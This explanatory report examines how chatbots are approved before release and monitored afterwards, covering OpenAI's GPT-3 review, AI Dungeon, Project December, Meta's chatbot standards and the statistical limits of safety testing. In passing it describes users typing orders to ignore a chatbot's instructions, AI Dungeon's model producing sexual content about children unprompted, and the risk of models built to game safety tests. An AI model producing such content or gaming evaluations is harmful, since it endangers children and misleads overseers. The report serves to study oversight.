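# Approval before release and controls after release for conversational AI products

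## How a chatbot reaches the public, and who can approve, watch or stop it

A conversational AI product lets people exchange open-ended messages with a language model, a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. The best-known examples are ChatGPT and Gemini, which take questions on almost anything. Others include health chatbots that discuss symptoms and treatments, game characters that improvise their lines, and companion chatbots that keep up a personal or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations. Before any of these products opens to the public, someone decides whether to allow it. The decision usually depends on whether the product looks reasonable, meaning that it has a permitted purpose, its makers have taken sensible precautions, and it did well in tests.

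ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and 1.2 billion at the end of September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, counted more than one billion monthly users of its Gemini app in October, up from 650 million a year before. The two companies' figures can't be added together because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both services. The figures probably also leave out people who use the same models inside other companies' products. Google's traffic from such products reached nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, more than four times the level of a year earlier.

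At this scale, even a rare harm affects many people. If something goes badly wrong for one user in a million in a given week, that is 1,200 of OpenAI's users. The prevalence of a behaviour or sign of harm is the share of users or conversations in which it occurs.

### The layers of a product

A chatbot is a language model with a good deal of other software around it. Suppose a company with ten employees makes a homework helper for pupils aged 11 to 16. It cannot afford to train its own model, so it rents one. The model supplier is the company that trains a model and offers it to others or uses it in its own products. The operator is the company or person that runs the product for the public. OpenAI is both the model supplier and the operator of ChatGPT.

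Each time a pupil types a message, the operator's server sends text to the supplier's computers through an API, a channel by which one program uses another, and gets text back. The supplier's model is general-purpose, and a law firm may be using the same one to draft contracts. Training gives the model some general habits, such as refusing to help with weapons, but none specific to homework.

The model becomes a homework helper mostly through a page of instructions, which the operator's software places before every conversation and the pupil never sees. They might tell the model to keep to school subjects, give hints rather than finished essays, and use words that a twelve-year-old knows. These instructions influence the model's answers but do not guarantee that it will comply. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for operators, recommends them to reduce the chance of unwanted output.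 It also advises operators to test whether a user can override them by typing an order to ignore them.

The helper's operator could next add filters, such as a safety classifier, which automatically labels messages or conversations as showing a given kind of risk. OpenAI offers one to operators for free. The operator could run every message and reply through it, hold back sexual replies, and show a helpline number when a pupil writes about self-harm.

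The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. The helper can seem to remember that a pupil finds fractions hard because the operator's software stores earlier messages, or notes on them, and sends them along with the new one. The stored material can also include personal details. If a pupil says in January that an essay is late because a parent is ill, the helper may mention the illness in March.

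The pupil sees a screen with a text box, a log-in, perhaps a question about age, and a button for reporting a bad answer. Some of the operator's choices here also affect safety, such as how long a message can be and whether a person reads the reports. The operator generally goes through an app store to put the chatbot on phones.

### Who can refuse a product before release

Pre-deployment approval is a decision, based on the evidence available before release, that an operator may offer a product to users. Several parties can make this decision about the homework helper, and they look at different things.

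The supplier limits what operators can release mostly through rules. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November forbids academic dishonesty, exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content, and automating high-stakes decisions in education without human review. These rules allow a helper that gives hints but not a service that writes essays for pupils to hand in, even though the two could share a model, filters and interface and differ by a few lines of instructions. OpenAI does not routinely review such products before release. It once reviewed applications, but in November 2022 it stopped asking operators to register them and turned to monitoring instead. It still requires prior approval in a few cases, including national security work and services that give third parties direct access to its models. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI also has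 a procedure for verifying organisations that use its API, and quoted an analyst who pointed out that the check does not extend to individual users.

The operator's own launch review comes closest to testing the finished product, because only the operator can test the instructions, filters, memory and interface together. OpenAI advises operators to test with both ordinary messages and attempts to break the product, and to consider whether a language model suits the purpose at all. In a company of ten, the reviewers may well have written the instructions themselves, and they will want to launch before the school year starts.

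Apple reviews every app and every update for its store. It reports in *App Review* that it reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours, and that over 40% of unresolved issues fall under its rule on completeness, which covers crashes, placeholder content and missing information. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) require the operator to supply a demonstration account, keep its servers running for the reviewer and describe new features in writing. Apple tells developers that its reviewers use an app as a user would, and not necessarily as a quality-assurance team would. A reviewer could therefore test a homework helper with a few messages about photosynthesis and conclude that it works.

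App stores set conditions on AI-generated content. In 2023 Apple refused to approve an update that added a ChatGPT-based writing feature to the email app BlueMail unless the developer raised the age rating from 4+ to 17+ or filtered the content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023). Google's Play store policy, *AI-Generated Content*, requires developers to prevent prohibited content and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. An operator can avoid these conditions by offering its chatbot on a website, and Apple itself points developers to the open internet for anything that does not fit its store.

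Only some chatbots need a regulator's approval before release. A homework helper needs no licence in most countries, but a chatbot that diagnoses illness may count as a medical device and need clearance. Even where no approval is needed, regulators may have powers after launch, and several legislatures passed laws in 2025 and 2026 that set continuing duties for chatbots.

### Who can watch it, and who can stop it

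Ongoing controls are everything people do to manage risk while a product is in use. One of these is monitoring, which means collecting and examining evidence of what the product does and what happens to its users. The operator is usually best placed to do this because the conversations pass through its servers and it knows which account each one belongs to.

As a supplier, OpenAI also keeps logs of API traffic, which may include the messages themselves, for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse. Some approved customers can keep their content out of these logs, but they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules. Staff may read some of what the classifiers flag. OpenAI says its reviewers look at flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation, because an automated system can detect a sign of concern but miss the intent behind it.

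An app store has only ratings, complaints and its reviewers' own tests, and a regulator often depends on complaints and press reports. None of these parties can see what a pupil does after closing the app, which is when the most serious harm would occur.

The means of acting on a problem are distributed just as unevenly. A restriction is a standing limit on who may use a product, for what, for how long or with which features. For example, the helper might close at ten in the evening or have no memory for pupils under 13. An intervention is an action taken in response to a detected problem, ranging from a message in one conversation to withdrawal of the product. The operator has the most precise tools for both. It can rewrite the instructions in minutes, suspend one account, or replace the released version with an earlier one, which is called a rollback.

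OpenAI, as the model's supplier, may hold back a reply while it runs additional checks. It may also block an individual user if the operator has attached an anonymous identifier to that user's messages. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. Without them, it can tell only that the problem comes from the helper, not which pupil is responsible. If high-risk requests continue after a warning, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the operator's access to the model, and every pupil loses the service. The checks currently cover suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so a pupil in despair would not trigger them. A pupil interested in toxins could lose access permanently, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier.

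Apple's main power over a chatbot is to remove its app from the App Store. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) describes new wording in Apple's guideline on user-generated content, under which Apple has previously threatened to remove the chatbot Grok. Under the new wording, if Apple finds content that breaks the rules, the developer must take it down and submit a plan for doing better, and Apple may remove the app until it sees improvement. Removal stops new downloads, but it does not ordinarily delete the app from phones that already have it, and it does not affect the operator's website.

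### Why open-ended conversation is hard to approve in advance

If the homework helper were a multiple-choice quiz, a tester could review the entire product by pressing each of the four buttons on every question and reading every response. OpenAI advises operators to move toward this design where possible, by letting users choose from a fixed list and returning vetted material instead of newly written text. A chatbot with a text box lets users type their own questions and writes new answers to them.

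Nobody can list every message that pupils might type into a chatbot. With a typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>100</sup>, possible messages of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10<sup>20</sup> messages, and a machine testing a million per second would take about three million years to try them all.

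The same message can also get different replies. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the helper declines to write a whole essay 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who makes the request ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing ten refusals (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90). The operator can set the software to always pick the most likely token, which removes most of this variation, but a pupil who phrases the request a little differently may still get the essay.

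Each reply depends, moreover, on what came before it. Write *s* for the operator's instructions, *m* for the stored memory, *u* for the user's messages and *r* for the replies. The reply at turn *t* is then a draw from

P(*r<sub>t</sub>* | *s*, *m*, *u*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *r*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *u<sub>t</sub>*)

and a change in anything to the right of the bar can change the answer. "How many would be too many?" is a harmless question after a problem about sharing sweets, and an alarming one after ten minutes on the subject of a grandmother's sleeping tablets. A tester who tries the question by itself learns little about either case. Some dangers do not fit inside a single exchange at all. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions,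 whereas its existing checks for customers whose data it does not retain evaluate each interaction separately.

Some risk, called residual risk, therefore remains after the precautions that an approval relied on are in place, and the approval does not show how large it is. The homework helper may pass every check: the supplier permits its purpose, the operator has written careful instructions and tested them, and Apple's reviewer has found a working app. Even if all these findings are correct, do they justify calling the helper safe for the pupils who will use it? If not, what must the operator, the supplier and the others do once it is in use?

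## What it means to approve an application as reasonable

A reviewer who approves the homework helper could mean that the rules permit its use, that the operator has taken reasonable precautions, that the residual risk is acceptable, or that the helper is safe. In ordinary speech people don't distinguish these claims, so a reviewer may establish only that the rules permit a product and leave parents believing that it is safe. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the next one is false.

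### Permitted, careful, acceptable, safe

A reviewer can tell whether the rules permit a use by comparing its description with the rules. Suppose two companies each apply to run "a chatbot that helps pupils with their homework". One has written careful instructions for the model and filters every reply, while the other sends whatever a pupil types straight to the model. The rules permit both because the use is the same, but only the first company has taken reasonable precautions.

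Precautions are reasonable if the operator did what one could fairly ask of a company in its position. A good deal of risk may be left all the same. Suppose the careful company has 200,000 pupils, and in a given month one in 1,000 of them writes something that suggests thoughts of suicide. The company has bought the best safety classifier on the market, which picks out 95% of these pupils. If *N* is the number of users, *p* the prevalence of the warning sign and *c* the share that the classifier catches, the number it misses each month is

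*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) = 200,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 10

The company's choice of classifier is reasonable, but a reviewer can't tell from the application whether ten missed pupils a month is acceptable. Before release, the company does not know *N* or *p*, and it has measured *c* only on test messages.

How much risk is acceptable depends on what people get in return and what they would do otherwise. A charity might offer a chatbot to people who face a six-month wait for a therapist. Its trustees know that the chatbot will sometimes give bad advice, and they accept this because the alternative is no help. They may well be right, but it would be odd to tell someone who followed the bad advice that the product was safe. The trustees may also have underestimated how often this happens, in which case their users face a greater risk than the one the trustees accepted.

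Whether a product is safe depends a lot on how strictly one takes the word. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a guide for developers, quotes the definition OpenAI used at the time, which begins "Freedom from conditions that can cause physical, psychological, or social harm to people". No product with a text box meets that standard, and neither do ordinary appliances such as kettles. A looser definition could count a product as safe if the actual risk to its users, rather than the risk estimated beforehand, is low enough to be worth taking. Even then, the claim is about what happens to people after release, which a reviewer cannot observe from an application.

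### The argument from reasonable to safe

Someone who concludes that a product is safe because the application was reasonable is relying on an argument like this one:

1. The operator has described the product truthfully, and the rules permit its purpose.
2. People will use the product for that purpose.
3. The operator and the reviewer have thought of the serious ways in which it could hurt someone.
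4. The precautions work on real users about as well as they seemed to in the application.
5. The rules exclude everything that is too dangerous to allow.
6. The product and its users stay as they were at the time of approval.
7. Therefore the product is safe.

The conclusion follows if all six premises are true. A reviewer can check the purpose against the rules with some confidence, but the other premises are partly forecasts or assumptions about the rules themselves. Even a reviewer who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, can be only about 53% sure that all six are true (0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.53). If one is false, the product may still turn out to be harmless, but the approval was not a good reason to think so.

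Operators update their products constantly, so the assumption that nothing changes rarely holds for long. The other assumptions are harder to judge in the abstract, but OpenAI's experience of approving applications one at a time for more than two years is a fair test of them.

### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

In June 2020, OpenAI (2020) began offering outside developers GPT-3, a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT. The company required every application to pass a "production review" before going live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use at the time, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to address misuse, and who the end users would be.

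These questions were sensible and went beyond whether a use was permitted. The question about misuse was about precautions, and the question about risk came close to covering what risk would remain after them. But reviewers had little evidence for the answers. According to Packt's *Going live*, OpenAI counted an application as live once more than five people received output from it, including the developer's own colleagues. A developer who exceeded five without approval could lose access immediately and permanently. So an application that had followed the rules had at most five users when it was reviewed, far too few to reveal a harm that affects one person in a thousand.

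On the form requesting a pre-launch review from OpenAI, developers stated how long inputs and outputs could be, described their users and listed their safeguards. They also sent a video, no more than two minutes long for each feature, that showed the application handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI needed to see only a few illustrative prompts and usually replied within two business days. The homework helper's developer could have met the requirement for an irrelevant or inappropriate input by showing the application politely refusing one rude message.

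OpenAI gave particular weight to whether an application was open-ended or constrained. It considered an application open-ended if users could easily generate large amounts of text by typing whatever they liked. A developer could constrain it by having a person check the output, limiting who had access, filtering content, capping message length, monitoring use or restricting topics. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* walks readers through building an application that answers questions only from a file of prepared answers, which OpenAI's guidelines put in the "almost-always approvable" category. Preferring constrained applications makes sense because reviewers don't have to guess whether users will stick to a product's intended purpose if they can do little else with it.

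OpenAI was much less willing to approve chatbots. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described plans for an open-ended chatbot called Raven, and a member of OpenAI's staff replied that such chatbots were "a disallowed use case". Another developer then quoted the guidelines, which were slightly less strict. OpenAI occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation if they could reliably keep to a few named topics. It banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots outright and held general friendship bots to a "very high bar", which in practice came close to a ban on companion chatbots.

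Staff gave their reasons in another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*. A chatbot might wrongly tell someone with a medical emergency that they did not need care. It might persuade users to believe harmful things about groups of people, encourage self-harm or gambling, or incite violence. OpenAI therefore wanted chatbots to have a clear business purpose or value to the user. The developer who had started the thread objected that the rules had changed halfway through a game's development and did not allow for a game character's lies and threats being part of the fiction. The developer also suspected that OpenAI had banned romantic replies to protect its reputation.

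The complaint about changing rules was fair, because a developer who builds for months toward one standard and is then held to another has reason to be annoyed. The point about fiction also has some force, since players don't take medical advice from a fantasy character. But a player can be in distress during a game, and a model doesn't always stay in character when it is supposed to. Another developer in the thread had built a general-knowledge chatbot with the content filters off. It answered questions about Hawaii very well, but when it was then asked whether using a certain word was racist, it repeatedly said it was not.

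### AI Dungeon

By late March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3. OpenAI told the public in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that it reviewed every application, approved only those that used the model responsibly, and watched for misuse. About a month later, OpenAI had to confront one of its best-known customers.

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game from Latitude, a startup in Utah. The player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched it in December 2019 with an earlier OpenAI model and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020, after OpenAI gave it early access. OpenAI later used the game in its marketing, as WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) recounts. By OpenAI's own criteria, the game was about as open-ended as an application could be. Yet OpenAI did not require Latitude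 to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, though it required most customers to do so.

In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI detected players whose prompts led Latitude's game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

Latitude had described its adventure game truthfully, and there was nothing objectionable about making one, but many players used it for sexual stories. One player discovered a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April, and analysed 188,000 of them. He found words suggesting sexually explicit content in 31%. A word search is a crude measure, and sexual stories involving only adults were a popular and mostly uncontroversial use of the game. Still, at nearly a third of the sample, sexual content was a major use that nobody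 would have guessed from the product's description.

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, recalls in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of an essay for the *New York Times*, that the AI in AI Dungeon started some of the sexual fantasies itself. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* partly explains why. In it, Latitude, the company behind the game, admits that it had given the model extra training on stories it had not screened properly, and that players found unsafe material among them. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but the problem persisted because OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe text. Some players lost their accounts over passages they had not written. OpenAI's reviewers had asked developers how they would deal with misuse by users, but that question does not cover unsafe text that the product generates without being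 asked.

Latitude's precautions also worked differently during play than they would have in a two-minute video. The company had added an optional "safe mode" that blocked suggestions containing certain words. Some players noticed that safe mode improved the erotic writing, because the model used analogies and euphemisms instead.

Players already knew about this. Within days of the launch in 2019, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged on Reddit that players had sent him examples that left them deeply uncomfortable. From the early months, players posted that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude says that it noticed the stories in 2021 and began the conversation, while OpenAI credits its own monitoring for the discovery. In either case, the evidence came from people using the game, and it existed before the game used GPT-3.

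The fix went badly. Latitude had very little time to decide between building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked much of the fantasy violence that adventure games rely on, and it hurriedly built its own. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning, and the system automatically banned some people who had done nothing wrong. Latitude's staff also began to read flagged private stories, which many players saw as a betrayal. The company stopped this in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes a new arrangement with OpenAI in which requests that triggered OpenAI's filter went to Latitude's own models, so players could continue under Latitude's narrower restrictions.

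OpenAI also changed its rules, which it had called "use case guidelines" and which dealt with kinds of application. In November 2021, according to its changelog, it renamed them "usage guidelines" and added a section on content. OpenAI (2021) explained that it was banning adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful from acceptable use. According to Adler, another reason was that staff worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, especially users who were struggling with their mental health.

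### Project December

OpenAI's other well-known confrontation that year was with one developer, Jason Rohrer, who had designed 19 video games mostly by himself. In September 2020 he opened a website called Project December, where visitors could pay five dollars to talk to ready-made characters such as Samantha, a warm companion, or C41N, an AI villain who regards people as cockroaches. Visitors could also create a character by writing a paragraph of description and one sample line of speech.

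One user, Joshua Barbeau, created a version of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. He talked to it for months and found that it eased his grief. Rohrer told the podcast CodeNewbie that he had not expected anyone to do this. He found out only because Barbeau posted part of the conversation on Reddit.

Project December was the kind of open-ended companion that OpenAI's guidelines almost entirely ruled out, yet it stayed online for most of a year. The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead* supposes that OpenAI had allowed it to launch. Rohrer's own explanation is that it existed "only by virtue of flying under OpenAI's radar". If he is right, the mandatory review failed because it never took place.

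After the *San Francisco Chronicle* published Barbeau's story in July 2021, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity to serve new visitors. OpenAI reviewed the product and replied that some users had found it valuable, but that it broke the guidelines in many ways. To keep access, Rohrer would have to stop users from designing their own characters, filter out sensitive topics, and install an automated tool to monitor conversations for toxic language. He refused, and in September OpenAI began to cut him off from GPT-3. Samantha ran for a while on weaker models before Rohrer closed the service, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021).

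Rohrer called the monitoring a gross violation of his users' privacy. He described talking to a chatbot as "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person is there to judge. For someone like Barbeau, this is hardly an exaggeration. Latitude's players made the same complaint, and Latitude eventually agreed with them. Rohrer also doubted that the monitoring would work. He argued that a system has to understand language to judge whether a sentence is safe, and that the only system that could do so at the time was GPT-3, the one OpenAI was worried about. The trouble over the eight-year-old laptop supports his argument, as does OpenAI's admission two months later that it couldn't reliably separate harmful from acceptable adult content. OpenAI does not appear to have shown him that Project December had hurt anybody.

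Rohrer's remaining argument was that his users were consenting adults. OpenAI had told him it feared that a depressed user might ask a chatbot whether to kill themselves and follow the answer, or let it decide their vote. He thought the idea that chatbots could be dangerous was "laughable". That view is hard to agree with now. Adler's essay mentions a family suing OpenAI over the suicide of their teenage son, who had confided in ChatGPT. It also mentions a 35-year-old man who killed himself after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he loved, which suggests that closing a companion chatbot is not always the cautious choice.

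Neither death is evidence about Project December. But Rohrer did not record conversations, so he could not have known whether one of his users was in danger. He knew about Barbeau because Barbeau chose to tell people, and a user who had a bad experience might have told nobody. Privacy is a strong objection to recording every conversation and letting staff read it, but a weaker objection to all monitoring. Without some evidence from use, the belief that the product was harmless rested on little more than the absence of complaints.

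### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

Other uses of GPT-3 besides AI Dungeon also surprised OpenAI. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, March 2022) reviews the company's nearly two years of supplying the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for dangers identified in its own and others' research, such as misleading political content and malicious software. It had since stopped hundreds of people or groups who were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products through spam and acting out racist fantasies.

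OpenAI distinguished uses it had not anticipated from uses it had anticipated but had not expected to be so common. Both challenge the assumption that reviewers have thought of the serious harms. More imagination might have helped with the unanticipated uses. OpenAI had already identified the others but misjudged how common they would be, which is very hard to estimate before there are any users. It had also misdirected some of its effort, for example by capping the length of outputs, which turned out to make little difference to violations. It admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

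Harm can also come from a mistaken idea of who the users will be, even when no one misuses the product. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes how Luke Whiting and a friend built a chatbot to entertain people. As thousands of messages came in, they noticed a significant number of their users were suffering. Some were close to homelessness, some expressed thoughts of self-harm, and a few talked to the chatbot incessantly. The founders shut it down. If a reviewer had asked beforehand who the users would be, the founders could have honestly answered "people looking for entertainment".

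### How the review ended

OpenAI relaxed its controls in stages. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list for access to GPT-3 but kept the review. On 25 October 2022, according to its changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval. They still filled in a registration form, where OpenAI told them they could launch as soon as they submitted it, provided they complied with its policies and sent an identifier for each end user. Developers confirmed their own compliance. On 9 November OpenAI dropped registration as well.

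Developers in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a forum thread about the October change, had mixed feelings. One welcomed the speed after long delays under the old system and called the new one "a sort of self-assessment". Another was wary of spending months on an application and learning only after release that they had misunderstood the rules. Approval under the old system had at least protected developers against that.

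Press reports put the end of the review several months later. On 1 March 2023, TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reported that OpenAI "will remove" its pre-launch review. Gizmodo (2023) quoted a post from the same day in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had removed it. Both reports were based on OpenAI's announcement *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, which lists the removal among changes made over the previous six months, a period that includes October and November 2022. The changelog dates are therefore correct, and OpenAI publicised the change in March.

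ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, three weeks after registration ended. It was the kind of open-ended chatbot that OpenAI's staff had told the maker of Raven was disallowed. By March 2023, Snapchat was using OpenAI's API to offer subscribers My AI, which OpenAI advertised as a "friendly, customizable chatbot". The models had improved, and OpenAI believed that its monitoring had too, so the change of policy may have been justified. But nobody had shown that the earlier worries about bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm were unfounded. OpenAI did keep some of its caution about companions. When it set rules for its store of custom chatbots in January 2024, it banned those that fostered romantic companionship (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*).

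### When the standard itself is wrong

The reviewers' rules in these earlier cases were arguably at least aimed at the right things, but at Meta the rules themselves were at fault.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed the contents of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", as Global News reported in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025). The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when they built and trained its chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

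Under these standards, it was acceptable for a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could also tell a child how attractive they were, although Meta did not allow it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta also permitted false statements about a living person's health if they came with a disclaimer, and it permitted a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable replies, only acceptable ones.

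Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone also conceded that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Error is a less believable explanation for a set of examples that carefully distinguish what a chatbot may and may not tell a child, and that several departments had approved, than for one bad example in a long document. US Senator Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, called the passage's inclusion inexplicable. Senator Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and version of the standards, and asked who had approved them and how long they had been in effect.

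Even a careful reviewer who found a Meta chatbot flirting with a 14-year-old would have had to mark the behaviour as acceptable, because the standards allowed it. Monitoring after release could fail in the same way if the people who label conversations use the same standards. It took journalists from outside the company to question the standards themselves. Meta afterwards blocked its chatbots from talking to teenagers about self-harm or romance, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

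### What review still does

A defender of application review could answer, with some justification, that it is meant to stop plainly bad products and make developers think about precautions before they have users, and that nobody should have expected it to prove safety.

A review before release might have stopped Dean.Bot, a campaign chatbot from early 2024. The startup Delphi built it with OpenAI's technology to impersonate Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, in conversation with potential supporters. OpenAI's policies prohibited this, but the company suspended the developer only after the chatbot had gone online (AI News, 2024). A reviewer could have seen the problem from one truthful sentence about the chatbot's purpose, without predicting how people might use it or testing its answers.

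Review also affected what developers built. Developers had to list their safeguards on a form, which gave those who wanted approval a reason to add some. In *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris advises readers to follow OpenAI's safety practices partly because doing so improves their chances of approval, even for an application that OpenAI would almost always approve anyway. For a small company like the one behind the homework helper, the form may have been the first time anyone asked what would happen if a user typed something inappropriate.

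It is hard to tell how much difference this made across all applications. In March 2023 a spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI felt comfortable ending the review partly because it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps". That might mean that the review caught very little, or equally that the guidelines had already deterred the worst applicants and the others had fixed their products before applying. OpenAI has not published how many developers gave up or changed their plans because of the review, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The spokesperson also described the old process as vetting an "app idea in concept", a fair description of a review based on a form and a short video. Such a review could expose a product like Dean.Bot, but not the problems with Latitude's fantasy adventure game.

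The deterrent works only on people who apply and tell the truth. Rohrer never went through the review, and a spammer selling dubious medicines could have described the business as marketing copy. A review that delays honest developers by a day or two is worthwhile if it prevents even a few bad launches, though some of the delays that developers complained about were evidently longer.

OpenAI still uses prior approval to grant exceptions to its rules. It may allow a partner to do something it otherwise prohibits, after considering who the partner is, what they propose, which safeguards apply and how they will comply. The permission covers only that partner, that use and those conditions.

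## Why tests before release miss some harms

OpenAI's reviewers judged GPT-3 applications from a form and a two-minute video. Suppliers and researchers can now run thousands of test conversations with a chatbot before release, often using one language model to play the user and another to mark the replies. These tests give far better evidence than a video, but a chatbot can do well in them and still harm people after release. This can happen for several reasons, and running more tests of the same kind would deal with only some of them.

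### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose the homework helper's operator runs *n* test conversations and finds no failure. If the helper fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent of one another, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

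After 100,000 clean tests, the operator can be fairly confident that the helper fails in no more than 3 conversations in 100,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. If the helper's 200,000 pupils each have ten conversations a month, a rate of 3 in 100,000 means 60 failures a month. ChatGPT probably handles a billion conversations in less than a week, and at the same rate 30,000 of them would fail.

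The worst failures can happen only in a small share of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 100,000 messages would therefore include about 50 of the first kind and ten of the second. Even if the chatbot answered all of these well, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6% on the first kind and 26% on the second.

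Even these bounds are too optimistic if the tests are not independent. An operator might write 1,000 scenarios and have a language model produce 100 variants of each. If the helper copes with one variant, it will probably cope with most of the others for the same reason, so they add little evidence. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of tests. With *m* variants of each scenario and a correlation ρ between the results of any two variants, it is

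*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 100 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the operator's 100,000 tests provide only as much information as about 1,980 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 150 in 100,000.

Published tests have this structure too. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and chatbots, based on 106 scenarios written by clinicians. It tested 18 chatbots under two sets of instructions, with about 900 conversations for each chatbot under each set. This is a sensible design for comparing chatbots, but 900 conversations are too few to reliably reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

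A tester also cannot count every reply in a long conversation as an independent test. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight worrying chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human company. In real conversations, these behaviours appeared in neighbouring replies far more often than they would have if replies were independent. The detectors also missed some instances. On replies that a person had labelled, the most accurate system found 76% of them. If a tester's system misses a quarter of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests with no detected failures rises from about 3/*n* to about 4/*n*.

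Tests can also lose their independence when the operator responds to a failure by rewriting the instructions and running the same tests again until they all pass. This is good engineering, but the final result shows mainly that the helper passes those particular tests.

### Prompts chosen for being difficult

Random messages include so few crises that testers write or select difficult messages. In October 2025, a new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of more than 1,000 challenging test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, because it chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. The remaining 9% is therefore not an estimate of the share of suicidal users ChatGPT was failing.

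Results on difficult prompts do not always show whether a new model will behave better or worse with real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared successive OpenAI models' results on the company's "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave, with the models' behavior in ChatGPT after release. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of challenging prompts on which the model helped with violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in actual use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. On extremism, the challenging prompts produced no failures in any of four successive models, while the rate in use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

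This is probably because prompts collected from an old model's failures show where that model was weak. Its successor has been trained against those weaknesses and may have developed others. A company may also start designing its models to do well on the test itself. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares this danger to the case of Volkswagen, whose engineers designed diesel cars to do well in emissions tests.

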